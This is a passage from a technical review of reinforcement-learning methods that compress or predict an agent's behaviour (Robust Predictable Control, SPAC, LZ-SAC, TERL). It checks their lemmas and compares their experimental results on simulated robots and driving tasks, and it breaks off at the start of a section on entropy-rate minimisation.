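A self-consistent model can still leave out a lot. For example, a code that never changes is perfectly predictable but useless. Training avoids this only because the agent needs some information to earn reward, and because $\lambda$ falls when the agent is under its information budget. The latent model also predicts only the code, so if the code leaves out pedestrians, the model can be right at every step while a pedestrian walks into the road. Its accuracy holds for the states the policy usually visits, so the agent may predict poorly after a hard push into an unfamiliar state.

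### Lemma 5.1: a floor under open-loop performance

Eysenbach and colleagues prove three lemmas about compressed policies. (Lemma numbers follow the preprint; the published version puts the preprint's Lemma 5.3 first and moves the other two down one place.) The first two compare a reactive policy, which computes each code from an observation, with an open-loop policy, which gets each code from the latent model.

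The lemmas mix units. Some of the formulas require nats, which are based on natural logarithms instead of logarithms to base 2. One bit is 0.693 nats.

Lemma 5.1 gives a minimum for the open-loop return when all rewards are positive. With $c_t$ as the information cost in nats,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,e^{x/\gamma},\qquad x=\mathbb{E}_{\text{reactive}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^t\big((1-\gamma)\ln r_t-c_t\big)\Big]$$

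The proof treats the discounted return as the final reward of an episode of random length. It then uses the fact that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The constants in the appendix are correct.

If an agent earns a reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, its return is 99. When the agent uses no information, the lemma guarantees an open-loop return of 99, so the bound is exact. Each bit of information in the discounted total halves the guarantee. At 0.3 bits a step, the total is 30 bits and the guaranteed return is 99 divided by $2^{30}$, or about one ten-millionth.

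Ordinary RPC training also does not maximise this lower bound. The lemma applies to an agent that maximises the logarithm of its reward with a fixed information penalty, which at this discount is 100 units of log reward per nat. RPC agents maximise the reward itself, with whatever penalty keeps them within their information budget.

### Lemma 5.2: the loss from not looking

Lemma 5.2 limits how much return the agent loses by switching to open-loop control:

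$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{reactive}}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{open}}[R]\ \le\ R_{\max}\sqrt{C/2}$$

$R$ is the discounted return, $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return, and $C$ is the discounted information cost of an episode in nats.

The proof in the appendix contains two slips that cancel. It first bounds the loss by $R_{\max}$ times the total absolute difference between the probabilities of whole trajectories under the two policies. This bound is twice as large as necessary when returns lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The proof then applies Pinsker's inequality, which relates this difference to the KL divergence, with a constant half as large as it should be. The final constant is right if returns can't be negative. If they can, the gap between the highest and lowest return has to replace $R_{\max}$.

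The proof also equates $C$, which discounts later costs, with an undiscounted KL divergence. Bounding the difference in expected reward at each step separately avoids this problem. By step $t$, the two policies' trajectories have a KL divergence of $K_t=c_1+\dots+c_t$, where each $c$ is now the average cost at that step. The expected rewards at step $t$ therefore differ by at most $r_{\max}\sqrt{K_t/2}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest single-step reward. Taking the discount-weighted average over all steps gives the lemma's formula again, with $R_{\max}$ as the return from earning $r_{\max}$ at every step.

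The lemma is correct, but at the budgets in the paper its bound doesn't restrict the loss. An agent with non-negative returns can't lose more than the highest possible return, $R_{\max}$, and the bound reaches that value when $C$ is 2 nats. If the agent uses a constant $c$ nats per step, then $C=c/(1-\gamma)$. At 0.3 bits per step and a discount of 0.99, $C$ is 20.8 nats, and the lemma limits the loss to $3.2R_{\max}$.

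Eysenbach and colleagues state the condition at the end of the proof: at a discount of 0.99, the average cost must be below 0.02 nats (0.029 bits) per step. The budgets in their experiments include 0.1, 0.3, 3 and 10 bits, all above that limit. The bound guarantees that the agent loses no more than a tenth of $R_{\max}$ only if the agent uses at most about one bit every 3,500 steps. The formulas also don't specify the base of the logarithm. If the code counted in nats and the paper reported the result as bits, $C$ would be 30 nats in the example above and the bound would be even weaker.

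The step-by-step version is a little more informative. At 0.3 bits a step, it limits the loss of reward to 32% of $r_{\max}$ at the first step and 97% at the ninth, but gives no limit from the tenth step on. Actual open-loop performance may be much better, but only experiments can show that.

### Lemma 5.3: performance in new environments

Lemma 5.3 concerns generalisation. It treats an environment with random events as a mixture of environments without them, each specified by a string of $b$ random bits. If $R(\hat M)$ is the policy's return in one such environment and $R(M)$ is its average over the mixture, the lemma states that

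$$P\big(|R(\hat M)-R(M)|>\epsilon\big)\ \le\ \frac{C+1}{2b\epsilon^2-1}$$

The proof consists of a reference to a theorem by Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*. Their theorem is about a learning algorithm that trains a classifier on $m$ independent examples. If the finished classifier carries at most $d$ bits of information about those examples, then

$$P\big(|\text{training error}-\text{true error}|>\epsilon\big)\ <\ \frac{d+1}{2m\epsilon^2-1}$$

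For example, if a classifier retains 100 bits of information about its 50,000 training examples, the probability that its training error differs from its true error by more than 0.1 is at most about 10%.

The lemma replaces $d$ with $C$ and $m$ with $b$, but the quantities in each pair are different. Bassily and colleagues' $d$ measures the information a classifier retains from training, while $C$ measures the information a policy takes from its observations as it runs. Their $m$ is the number of training examples, while $b$ is the number of random bits that specify a single environment.

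A simple case shows that the lemma is false as stated. Suppose 1,000 random bits specify a maze. One bit decides whether the exit is on the left or the right, and the other 999 decide the colours of the floor tiles. A policy of always turning left uses no information, so $C$ is 0. It scores 1 in half the mazes and 0 in the other half, for an average of 0.5, so its score in every maze is 0.5 away from the average. With $\epsilon$ at 0.4, the lemma implies that the probability of a gap larger than 0.4 is at most 0.3%, but the true probability is 100%.

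A low budget doesn't prevent memorisation either. An agent that trains on 500 of these mazes could learn to recognise each one by its tiles and remember which way to turn. It would use only 1 bit in each maze, while its weights stored up to 500 bits about the training set. In a new maze, it would do no better than chance. To apply Bassily and colleagues' theorem, a designer would have to limit what the weights retain from training, which RPC's budget doesn't do.

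## What the Robust Predictable Control agents did

Eysenbach and colleagues trained RPC agents to control simulated robots, a car in traffic, and a robot arm. The agents saved bits by ignoring detail, by predicting instead of looking, and by steering towards easier situations. No task gave them an easy way to save bits by reshaping their surroundings, so the experiments don't show whether an RPC agent would do that.

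### More reward for the same number of bits

The first experiment compared RPC with other compression methods at equal budgets. Eysenbach and colleagues used four robot tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of reinforcement-learning problems, and two tasks in which the agent sees only images. They trained each method five times.

Two of the rival methods were bottlenecks, one from Igl and colleagues and the other from Lu and colleagues. The third combined a bottleneck with a recurrent network. It needed too much computing power for the image tasks, so it ran only on the other four tasks.

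The paper gives exact returns for Walker, a two-legged robot that has to move forward, at a budget of 0.3 bits per observation:

| Method | Prior | Penalty in the reward | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPC | Predicted from the last code and action | Yes | 3,562 |
| Bottleneck with a recurrent network | Fixed | Yes | 1,978 |
| Bottleneck of Lu and colleagues | Fixed | Yes | About 530 |
| Bottleneck of Igl and colleagues | Fixed | No | About 530 |

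(The paper's own comparison table marks the method of Lu and colleagues as having no penalty in the reward. That contradicts the paper's text and the name it gives the method, "VIB+reward", so it is probably a slip.)

In the conference abstract, Eysenbach and colleagues report that RPC earned up to five times the reward of a standard bottleneck, but the Walker figures give a ratio of 6.7. RPC also earned more reward than competing methods at the same budget on almost all the other tasks, especially when the budget was small.

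The two simple bottlenecks scored about the same on Walker, so moving the penalty into the reward made little difference there. RPC differs from Lu and colleagues' bottleneck only in its predicted prior, so that prior must account for the rise from 530 to 3,562.

Codes with the same budget can still contain different amounts of information. RPC counts only the information that the latent model didn't predict, so if the legs move as expected, the code can include the position of each leg while using almost none of the budget. The Walker result is good evidence that prediction saves bits, but it doesn't show how much detail the agent ignored.

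A Walker episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a budget of 0.3 bits per observation comes to at most about 300 bits per episode. That is less than the 544 bits needed to store a single observation, which consists of 17 numbers at 32 bits each.

The recurrent network has a memory, so in theory it could have learned to predict as RPC does. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest it did worse because recurrent networks are hard to train. RPC also trained about 25% faster.

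Compression also changed how the robots walked. On one locomotion task, the agent needed many more bits each time it touched the ground. Compressed agents took bigger steps, so they touched the ground less often. This is a form of steering, although the agent was choosing between positions of its own body.

### Fewer overtakes and longer gaps

Two driving tasks, which Eysenbach and colleagues adapted from an open-source traffic simulator, show steering more clearly. The original task is an exercise in risk management, according to *Two Way*, a page in the Farama Foundation's current documentation for the simulator. The agent drives on a two-way road and can progress faster by overtaking slower cars, but it must use the oncoming lane to do so.

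In the first task, agents earned reward for driving along the road as fast as possible without hitting anyone. The agents often crashed at first, so Eysenbach and colleagues added a penalty of 50 for a crash. They then trained agents for 100,000 steps with different bit budgets. The fewer bits an agent used, the fewer cars it passed. They say this is because overtaking takes many bits of information about where the other cars are.

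In the second task, the agent had to stay in its own lane behind another car. The reward was $(x/2000)^{10}$, where $x$ is the distance travelled, to encourage aggressive driving. The car in front sets the pace, so an agent that drops back falls behind by only the extra length of the gap, but the high power magnifies the loss in reward. For example, an agent that travels 985 metres when it could have travelled 1,000 earns 14% less, whereas it would earn only 1.5% less if the reward were proportional to distance.

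An agent with a budget of 0.1 bits per observation still kept more than 30 metres behind the car in front. The agent used more bits per observation when it was within 15 metres of another car, so keeping a longer gap avoided situations that would have used up its budget.

A gap of 30 metres is cautious only by comparison with the uncompressed agents. The Farama Foundation's *Behavior* gives the fixed formula that the simulator's own cars follow. In the current version, a car moving at the same speed as the one in front aims for a gap of 10 metres plus the distance it covers in 1.5 seconds, which is 46 metres at 24 metres per second.

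The driving results fit the theory that agents take the information penalty into account when they plan, but noise in the code could also explain them. If that noise made agents crash more often at close range, they would have learned to keep their distance even if they ignored the penalty when planning. An agent with the penalty only in its training loss could have separated the two explanations. Eysenbach and colleagues compared RPC agents with different budgets on these tasks, but didn't report results for such an agent.

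### Whether the agents could have altered their surroundings

The driving tasks are the only ones in the paper with other road users, so they are the natural place to look for agents reshaping their environment. The Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.two_way_env* shows what the agent can affect in the current version, which may differ in detail from the one used in 2021. The program places three cars ahead of the agent and two in the oncoming lane, and prevents all five from changing lanes. Each car's acceleration depends on its own target speed and on the distance and speed of the vehicle in front.

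A car that follows another therefore does not influence it. In the second driving task, the agent could change how many bits it needed only by changing its own position.

In the first task, the agent could influence another car by getting in front of it, for example by overtaking and then slowing down to hold up the traffic behind. But overtaking takes many bits, driving slowly would lose reward, and holding up the cars behind wouldn't make the road ahead any easier to predict.

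A crash would be a more drastic way to save bits, because in the current version it ends the episode and the agent uses no further information. The penalty of 50 discouraged crashing, and nothing in the paper suggests that the early crashes happened because they saved bits.

The other tasks offered even less scope for making the environment predictable. The running robots' environment contains only the ground. The robot arm moves objects, but it is rewarded for moving them, so it would be hard to tell whether it moved an object to save bits or to earn reward.

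None of these agents had an easy way to make traffic stop or to close a lane. An agent that had one might have used it, so the driving results support a narrower claim, that a compressed agent steers when steering is available and reshaping the environment isn't.

### Acting on predictions when observations are missing

Eysenbach and colleagues next tested how well agents could act when observations were missing. At each step they withheld the observation with a fixed probability, which they varied from 0 to 1 (fully open-loop control). When it had no observation, the RPC agent used its latent model's prediction as its code.

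The test used Walker, with a budget of 3 bits, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, with a budget of 0.1 bits. Both budgets are above 0.029 bits per step, the point at which Lemma 5.2 stops limiting the loss from open-loop control, so the case for RPC depends on the measured results.

Two of the comparison agents were ordinary reinforcement-learning policies. Eysenbach and colleagues gave each a learned model to fill in missing observations. One model predicted the next state, and the other predicted an internal code. Both models had the same architecture as RPC's latent model. The third comparison agent was the recurrent bottleneck, which received a random draw from its prior whenever an observation was missing. No agent encountered missing observations during training.

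All the methods did about equally well when they received every observation, but RPC earned more reward than the others once a large share of the observations was missing. Having a model isn't enough to explain this, because the ordinary policies had one too. Unlike RPC's policy, they hadn't trained along with the model to go where it predicts well.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the advantage came from better predictions and how much from more predictable movement. RPC trains both at once, and the ordinary policies had neither the compressed code nor the incentive to move predictably. One could separate the two by fitting a fresh model to the movements of a trained RPC agent. If that model worked as well as RPC's own, the advantage would be due to the predictable movement.

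The appendix has a more direct check on the latent model. On HalfCheetah, Eysenbach and colleagues had the model predict a series of codes without any new observations, then compared these with the codes the encoder produced from the real observations. They plotted the six numbers in the code that varied most, and the predictions matched closely. This is a favourable case, though, because a robot running on flat ground repeats the same cycle of movements and causes almost everything that happens.

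### What the code contains

A small budget leaves most of the 50 numbers in an RPC agent's code with almost no bits. Eysenbach and colleagues sampled states at random on HalfCheetah and measured how many bits each policy used for each number. An uncompressed policy used all 50 numbers, one with a budget of 10 bits used 10, and one with a budget of 0.3 bits used 2.

Robust Predictable Control describes such codes as sparse, which suggests that the agent ignores nearly everything. But the measurement compares the encoder's output with the latent model's prediction, so a number in the code can score near zero either because it never changes or because the model predicts how it changes. A number that tracks the swing of a leg could vary throughout the run and still count as unused. The result therefore reflects a mixture of ignoring and predicting, in unknown proportions.

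Eysenbach and colleagues also asked whether agents use more bits from more valuable observations. They define an observation's value as the extra reward an optimal agent could earn by using it instead of relying on a prediction. The agent should use an observation only if its value exceeds its cost. They plotted value against cost for many states on HalfCheetah, with a budget of 10 bits, and found that the agent did use more bits from more valuable observations.

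The formula in the appendix doesn't quite match that account. It takes the expected return given the new code and subtracts the expected return given the previous code. Read literally, this measures whether the observation was good or bad news. If the car in front brakes, a driver's expected return falls, so the formula gives the observation a negative value just when the driver most needs it. In Murphy's two-move problem, by contrast, seeing the outcome of the first move is worth 10 whichever way it turns out.

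If the plot follows the printed formula, it shows that the agent used more bits when things went better than expected, which would be a weaker result than the one the paper describes. The holes and cliffs in Wu and Sims's grid worlds give clearer evidence that agents save their bits for important moments.

### Attacks, heavier bodies and slippery ground

The remaining robustness tests used Ant, the four-legged robot. In the first, an attacker altered the robot's physical state, within a set limit, to minimise its future return. Eysenbach and colleagues repeated the attack on 20 states from each policy's own runs. The policy with a budget of 0.3 bits withstood larger changes than the uncompressed policy. Agents that used 3 bits or more flipped over, while those that used fewer stayed upright.

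Each policy faced the attack in states it had reached by itself, so some of the difference may come from where each policy steered the robot. A robot that keeps to stable positions is harder to knock over, whatever its code contains. The uncompressed policy was most vulnerable just before the robot's feet left the ground, when its actions determine the robot's path through the air.

In the second test, the attacker changed only the agent's observations, at every step of an episode. Policies that used fewer bits again earned more reward. The most likely cause here is that these policies ignored more detail, since a false observation can do harm only through the parts that the policy encodes.

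However, the attack was fairly weak. The attacker improved each false observation in only three steps, by following the gradient of the critic's estimate. An encoder with random noise can make such gradients less reliable, so an attack with more steps might do better. Eysenbach and colleagues claim only that compression is a simple way to get some robustness, not necessarily the best way.

They then changed the robot's physics after training. In one test they multiplied the mass of every body part by a fixed factor, and in another they reduced the friction of every surface on the robot. Compressed policies worked better than an uncompressed one when the body was heavy and when friction was low. Comparing policies at 0.3 and 3 bits showed a trade-off between performance and robustness.

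Eysenbach and colleagues used much larger changes than earlier studies had, because they found that ordinary reinforcement learning already handled the smaller ones. For a robot that will face only slight changes in weight or grip, these tests give little reason to accept the lower reward that comes with a tight budget.

### Reusing codes in new tasks

If a single code stands for a whole sequence of actions, an agent might solve a new task by picking the right code at the start. Eysenbach and colleagues tried this with a simulated robot arm. They first trained RPC to push an object to a goal, with the object and goal in different places each time. For this experiment they cut the code from 50 numbers to 3.

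They then froze the policy and the latent model, and used a program to search for codes that earned a high reward on a given task. In each trial, the program proposed one or two codes, and the arm followed each open-loop for 75 or 100 steps, depending on the task.

The search found a single code that solved the original pushing task. The search also made much faster progress than the alternatives on three new tasks: pressing a button, opening a drawer and pushing an object with a wall in the way. The wall task required two codes, so six numbers determined 200 steps of movement.

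Repeating one fixed action, which can move the arm to a chosen position, did worse. The same search with an untrained policy and model also did worse, which shows that the useful movements came from training. Soft actor-critic, which learned each task from scratch, was slower at first but eventually overtook RPC on the wall task.

This is the purest example of relying on prediction instead of observation, because the arm uses no observations during a trial. The search program gets the total reward as feedback between trials. That works for a task that can be safely repeated many times, but an arm that knocks the object off course halfway through a trial cannot detect that it has done so.

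### The price of compression

Eysenbach and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that a policy that uses few bits will often earn less reward on the task it was trained for, which they think is probably unavoidable. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) later reported the same problem with its own version of RPC, which scored below soft actor-critic on five of six locomotion tasks.

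The other limitation they name is that penalising information can hinder exploration. An agent that is still learning may gain most from the states that are hardest to compress, but the penalty pushes it away from them. For instance, a driver that never comes near another car gets little practice at overtaking and can't find out whether it would become easier. The agent's model may then stay poor in the states it avoids, which keeps the penalty for visiting them high.

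Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that an agent could seek out information while exploring and save bits only when improving its policy. Goyal and colleagues had already done something close to the exploration part with their bonus for visiting information-heavy states. The RPC experiments didn't test the combination.

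## Agents rewarded for repetitive action sequences

Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, counted bits in the agent's actions alone, rather than in its internal code as RPC does. They reasoned that walking and running repeat the same movements, so the actions of a good walker should compress well. They built two agents that receive more reward when each action can be predicted from the actions before it.

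### Predicting an action from earlier actions

The Soft Predictable Actor-Critic (SPAC) takes MIRACLE's objective and changes the prior. MIRACLE compares each action with the agent's long-run mix of actions. SPAC compares it with the forecast of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, which sees up to 20 of the agent's latest actions:

$$\tilde r_t = r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\big[\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\log q(a_t\mid a_{t-\tau},\dots,a_{t-1})\big]$$

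The policy $\pi$ still chooses actions based on the current state, which the transformer $q$ does not receive as input. On average, the term in brackets equals $I(A_t;S_t\mid A_{t-\tau:t-1})$ plus the usual overestimate from an imperfect prior. The agent is therefore penalised for any information the state provides about its current action beyond what its recent actions already provide.

Suppose a robot pushes off with its left and right legs in turn for 100 steps, choosing each leg based on its posture. MIRACLE's prior gives each leg a probability of one half, so every push counts as 1 bit of information, for a total of 100 bits. With a perfect forecast from past actions, only the first push would add to the total.

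Saanum and colleagues show the same difference in a small grid world where the shortest path alternates between "up" and "right". MIRACLE goes all the way up and then all the way right. The agents with sequence priors take the alternating path, because a regular alternation is as easy to predict as a straight line.

SPAC penalises an agent only for reacting irregularly, so information that never affects its actions carries no penalty. RPC penalises an agent whenever a flickering light gets into its code, even if the light never affects the agent's actions.

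### Acting so as to signal

Saanum and colleagues point out that this reward gives the agent a reason to visit states where its actions will be predictable (steering), for instance by moving back and forth between states in a regular cycle. They also point out that it gives the agent a reason to act in ways that help the transformer predict it later, including by signalling what it is about to do.

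With a perfect predictor, signalling an action in advance doesn't reduce the total number of bits needed to encode an agent's behaviour. Suppose a robot will turn left or right depending on where its goal is. If its earlier actions are the same in both cases, the turn takes 1 bit to encode. If it starts drifting left beforehand, the turn becomes predictable, but the drift now takes 1 bit because it reveals the same information. Discounting makes signalling slightly worse, because the earlier bit counts slightly more.

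Signalling can reduce a robot's total penalty when the transformer would otherwise repeatedly fail to predict its actions. The transformer predicts each action from at most the previous 20. A robot that has to act on the same fact every 30 steps would incur a 1-bit penalty each time, unless some small, regular movement kept the fact encoded in the last 20 actions. Saanum and colleagues report no test for such behaviour. If it arose, the movements would only have to be readable by the transformer, whereas research on legible robot motion looks for movements that people can read.

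### A file compressor as the prior

SPAC's prior and policy both change during training, so the agent is chasing a moving target. The second agent, LZ-SAC, uses a fixed prior instead: LZ4, an ordinary program for compressing files. LZ4 looks for stretches of data that have occurred before and replaces each one with a short reference to the earlier copy. If $L$ is the length of the compressed record, the reward is

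$$\tilde r_t = r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\big[\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+L(a_{t-\tau:t})-L(a_{t-\tau:t-1})\big]$$

The difference between the two lengths is the space the newest action takes up. The record can cover up to 40% of an episode, which is much longer than the transformer's memory.

LZ4 finds only exact repeats, and the actions are continuous numbers, so the program has to round them first. Saanum and colleagues found that LZ-SAC lost its advantage when the rounding was so fine that no sequence repeated or so coarse that every sequence looked alike. It did best, on average, with two decimal places.

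The two parts of the penalty are also on different scales. The $\log\pi$ term is in nats. The paper describes the compressed length as a number of bits, but the code in its appendix would return bytes, and one byte is about 5.5 nats. In tests with camera images, Saanum and colleagues tried halving the length term, which helped slightly.

### Results on eight control tasks

Saanum and colleagues compared both agents with soft actor-critic, MIRACLE and RPC on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots. They trained each agent five times for a million steps. LZ-SAC learned faster than the three older methods on most tasks, often finished with a higher score, and at worst matched soft actor-critic. Making soft actor-critic less random did not bring it level with LZ-SAC, so LZ-SAC's advantage did not come only from acting more deterministically.

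SPAC performed best on two tasks, swinging up a two-link pendulum and steering a fish. On the hopping, running and walking robots, it earned roughly 75% of LZ-SAC's reward. There it had drastically simplified its movements, holding some joints at a constant setting, switching others between two extremes, and in one case walking mostly by pushing with the left leg.

To measure information efficiency, Saanum and colleagues divided each agent's return by the bits it used. SPAC came first on five tasks, LZ-SAC on two and soft actor-critic on one. The policies ran without randomness, so the mutual information between state and action equalled the entropy of the actions. This entropy doesn't depend on the order of the actions, so the robot with alternating legs still uses 1 bit per step by this measure. SPAC's score therefore benefits from its small repertoire of actions but not from any rhythm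 in them, which the method was designed to encourage.

The evidence on noisy observations is mixed. LZ-SAC had the highest return at every noise level, but it also had the highest return without noise, and it lost a larger share of its return than SPAC or MIRACLE did. In the published version, LZ-SAC fell to 20% of its normal performance and soft actor-critic fell to 17%. In the first version, Saanum and colleagues reported 28% for LZ-SAC and 30% for soft actor-critic. Because the order reversed between versions, the comparison is weak evidence that LZ-SAC is more robust than soft actor-critic.

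### Carrying on after 15 actions

In the open-loop test, each agent chose its first 15 actions normally. The prior then generated the rest from the actions so far, with no further observations. For the running robot Cheetah, the program repeats each choice four times and an episode has 250 choices, so the prior made 94% of them.

The transformer generally earned the most. On the fish task, after 15 normal actions it did worse than random actions, but after 25 it did better. LZ4 came close to the transformer on Cheetah and on the running version of Walker, although it had learned nothing about either robot. It favoured whichever next action would compress best, which in practice continued the rhythm the policy had started.

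Saanum and colleagues left RPC out of the test because, they say, it has the same prior over actions as soft actor-critic. But RPC's latent model is partly meant to let the agent act without observations, so the test lacks the most relevant competitor.

Locomotion is also easy to do without feedback. *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (2023) showed that simple oscillators with at most a few dozen parameters could learn to move robots. Every target joint position could be computed in advance, and a low-level controller then turned those positions into motor torques. An action prior that keeps a robot running is therefore capturing a regularity that comes from the task.

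LZ-SAC did well on other kinds of tasks. On three robot-arm tasks, it reached higher success rates sooner than soft actor-critic, often completing the task in a single smooth movement.

In all of this work, the compressor was applied only to the agent's own actions. The choice of what to compress matters a great deal. *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (2023) includes an agent that was rewarded when the positions of the objects around it compressed well, and it arranged the objects into regular shapes and patterns. This agent did reshape its environment, but it was rewarded directly for doing so.

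### Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning

You and colleagues objected that SPAC's predictor works blind. It doesn't see the state, so its errors are large and say little about how regular the behaviour is. Their own method, Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning (TERL), penalises the entropy of the action sequence once the sequence of internal codes is known. They can't compute that entropy exactly, so they use an upper bound from a learned predictor:

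$$H(a_{1:T-1}\mid z_{1:T})\ \le\ -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\log q(a_t\mid z_t,z_{t+1},a_{t-1})\Big]$$

As with the earlier bounds, the gap shrinks as the predictor improves. The reward becomes

$$\tilde r_t = r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda\log q(a_t\mid z_t,z_{t+1},a_{t-1})$$

TERL penalises the entropy that remains in the actions once the state is known. SPAC and MIRACLE penalise the total entropy of the actions minus this remaining entropy. TERL's formula therefore looks similar to SPAC's, but its penalty doesn't measure how much information the actions carry about the state.

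The junction example, where the exit is on the left or right with equal odds, shows how far apart the two penalties are:

| Policy | Bits used | Entropy of the action once the exit's side is known |
|---|---|---|
| Always turn towards the exit | 1 | 0 |
| Turn towards the exit nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Toss a coin | 0 | 1 |
| Always turn left | 0 | 0 |

When an agent goes from tossing a coin to always finding the exit, it uses one more bit of information, but the entropy that TERL penalises falls by one bit. TERL would barely penalise an agent that read every pixel it received and reacted to each one in a fixed way, provided the predictor could learn the reaction. TERL also doesn't limit what goes into the code, which is a list of 30 numbers with no noise added.

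TERL's predictor also takes the code for the next state as input. At the junction, this code shows which way the agent went, so even the coin-tossing agent would incur no penalty. The penalty applies only to actions that a small network can't infer from the states before and after and the previous action. Smooth, cyclical movement keeps this penalty low, but so does any consistent reaction.

You et al. acknowledge that such a penalty could hurt performance in tasks that demand unpredictable behaviour, such as poker. A good bluffer acts at random given the cards. TERL discourages this randomness, but a penalty on information use does not, because a random bluff uses no information from the cards.

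You et al. gave predictability a very small weight in their experiments, setting $\lambda$ to 0.00001 on five tasks and 0.0001 on the sixth. They also kept soft actor-critic's bonus for random actions, whose weight starts at 0.1. If a humanoid robot with 21 actions made each of them twice as precisely predictable, the smaller $\lambda$ would add about 0.15 to its reward over a 1,000-step episode, in a task where it scores 479.

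They also tried larger penalty weights on Walker's walking task. Raising the weight from 0.0001 to 0.001 shrank the compressed record of the robot's movements by only 2%, and halving it took a weight of 0.01. I therefore doubt that the penalty itself did much at the strengths they used. They conjecture that TERL's gains come from more predictable behaviour, and describe soft actor-critic as TERL with $\lambda = 0$. But TERL also adds a learned encoder, so an agent with that encoder and no penalty would have been a better comparison.

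### The test with 20 training runs

Whatever explains TERL's own results, the paper contains a useful outside test of the older methods. You and colleagues trained every agent 20 times on each of six locomotion tasks. They ran RPC both from its original code and in their own version, which shares its underlying code with the other methods. The average scores were:

| Task | TERL | Soft actor-critic | RPC (new version) | RPC (original code) | LZ-SAC |
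|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 Walk | 137 | 85 | 26 | 34 | 5 |
| Hopper Stand | 920 | 683 | 568 | 476 | 593 |
| Walker Walk | 972 | 962 | 940 | 951 | 939 |
| Cheetah Run | 842 | 811 | 772 | 636 | 787 |
| Humanoid Walk | 479 | 317 | 53 | 2 | 1 |
| Quadruped Walk | 918 | 738 | 842 | 598 | 595 |

H1 and Humanoid are two-legged robots with 19 and 21 actions to set at each step, compared with 12 or fewer for the rest. RPC and LZ-SAC hardly learned to make them walk. The new version of RPC beat soft actor-critic only on Quadruped Walk, and their margins of error overlap there. The two versions of RPC also differ by as much as 244 points on the same task, which is another reason not to read much into modest differences between methods.

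### Why LZ-SAC fell back

LZ-SAC matched or beat soft actor-critic on all eight of Saanum and colleagues' control tasks, but here it did worse on all six. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same result on eight tasks, five of them from Saanum and colleagues' set, again with 20 training runs. The six-task tests and the 2025 tests aren't independent, though. They share two authors and four tasks, and the older methods' scores on those four tasks are identical.

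The collapse on the humanoids is the easiest result to explain, because Saanum and colleagues never tuned $\lambda$ for anything like a humanoid. They had to lower it from 0.1 to 0.02 on three of their tasks, and in their image tests a still lower value worked best for robots with many actions. A robot that keeps falling over earns almost nothing from walking, so repeating one pose may be the safest way to raise its total reward.

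LZ-SAC also applies its full penalty from the first step. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied a simpler penalty on changes between successive actions. They argue that a strong penalty at the start of training can stop a policy from finding rewarding behaviour, and that raising it gradually preserves more of the return. This can't fully explain the results on Humanoid Walk, because RPC raises its penalty gradually and still scored only 53.

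On the other tasks, the soft actor-critic baseline had probably improved. You and colleagues note that their scores for it are higher than those in earlier work. They gave it the same settings as their new method, including a learning rate a tenth of the one Saanum and colleagues had used, and ran LZ-SAC with the settings from its official code. Saanum and colleagues had also tuned how many times the program repeats each action on the hopping and walking robots, which affects both how fast an agent learns and how compressible its actions are. Five training runs are also few for a task like Hopper Stand, where even 20 runs leave a margin of error of around 90 points on LZ-SAC's average.

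LZ-SAC may not have produced regular behaviour at all. On a task where a robot finger spins an object, You et al. trained a fresh network to predict each agent's actions several steps ahead. Its error three steps ahead was 0.96 for LZ-SAC and 0.78 for soft actor-critic, and ten steps ahead the two were about equal. A smooth cycle that varies slightly each time contains few exact repeats, so the LZ4-based reward for it may be small.

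### How much robustness RPC gained

You and colleagues also changed the robots' mass and added noise after training. These are the percentages of its normal return that each method kept, averaged over the six tasks:

| Change | TERL | Soft actor-critic | RPC | LZ-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass × 0.5 | 75.5 | 69.7 | 73.7 | 66.0 |
| Body mass × 1.5 | 80.3 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 78.6 |
| Strongest noise in actions | 90.1 | 89.1 | 90.7 | 68.4 |
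| Strongest noise in observations | 78.8 | 77.7 | 79.9 | 73.1 |

RPC kept slightly more of its performance than soft actor-critic in every test. The difference was 5.5 percentage points with the heavier body, 4 with the lighter one, and about 2 with either kind of noise. TERL's advantage under the strongest observation noise was only 1.1 points, which is unsurprising because TERL doesn't limit how much information the agent takes from its sensors.

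Even RPC's small lead may be overstated. The percentages come from scores pooled across tasks, so a task that a method never learned adds little to its total. The two humanoids supply about 27% of soft actor-critic's pooled score but only 8% of RPC's. Humanoids are probably the easiest robots to topple, in which case RPC's percentage mostly reflects its performance on more stable robots.

With the heavier body, RPC earned less reward than soft actor-critic in absolute terms. When scores are scaled so that the best method's normal score on each task is 1, soft actor-critic averaged 0.58 across the six tasks and RPC averaged 0.49.

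These results don't refute the tests on Ant, where Eysenbach et al. used larger disturbances and tight budgets. You et al. chose RPC's budget for best performance, so the limit was probably looser and gave less of whatever protection a tight one provides. RPC still made behaviour more predictable, even though it has no term that rewards regular actions. In the finger-spinning test, the network's error three steps ahead was 0.34 for RPC and 0.78 for soft actor-critic.

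## Agents rewarded for predictable trajectories: entropy-rate minimisation

SPAC and TERL reward an agent for actions that are easy to predict. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (2023, revised June 2025), Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues instead reward an agent when the sequence of states it passes through is easy to predict. They call the method Predictability-Aware RL (PARL) and had in mind robots that work near people. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a robot no incentive to move in ways others can predict, and many algorithms reward random actions to encourage exploration.

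### The entropy rate

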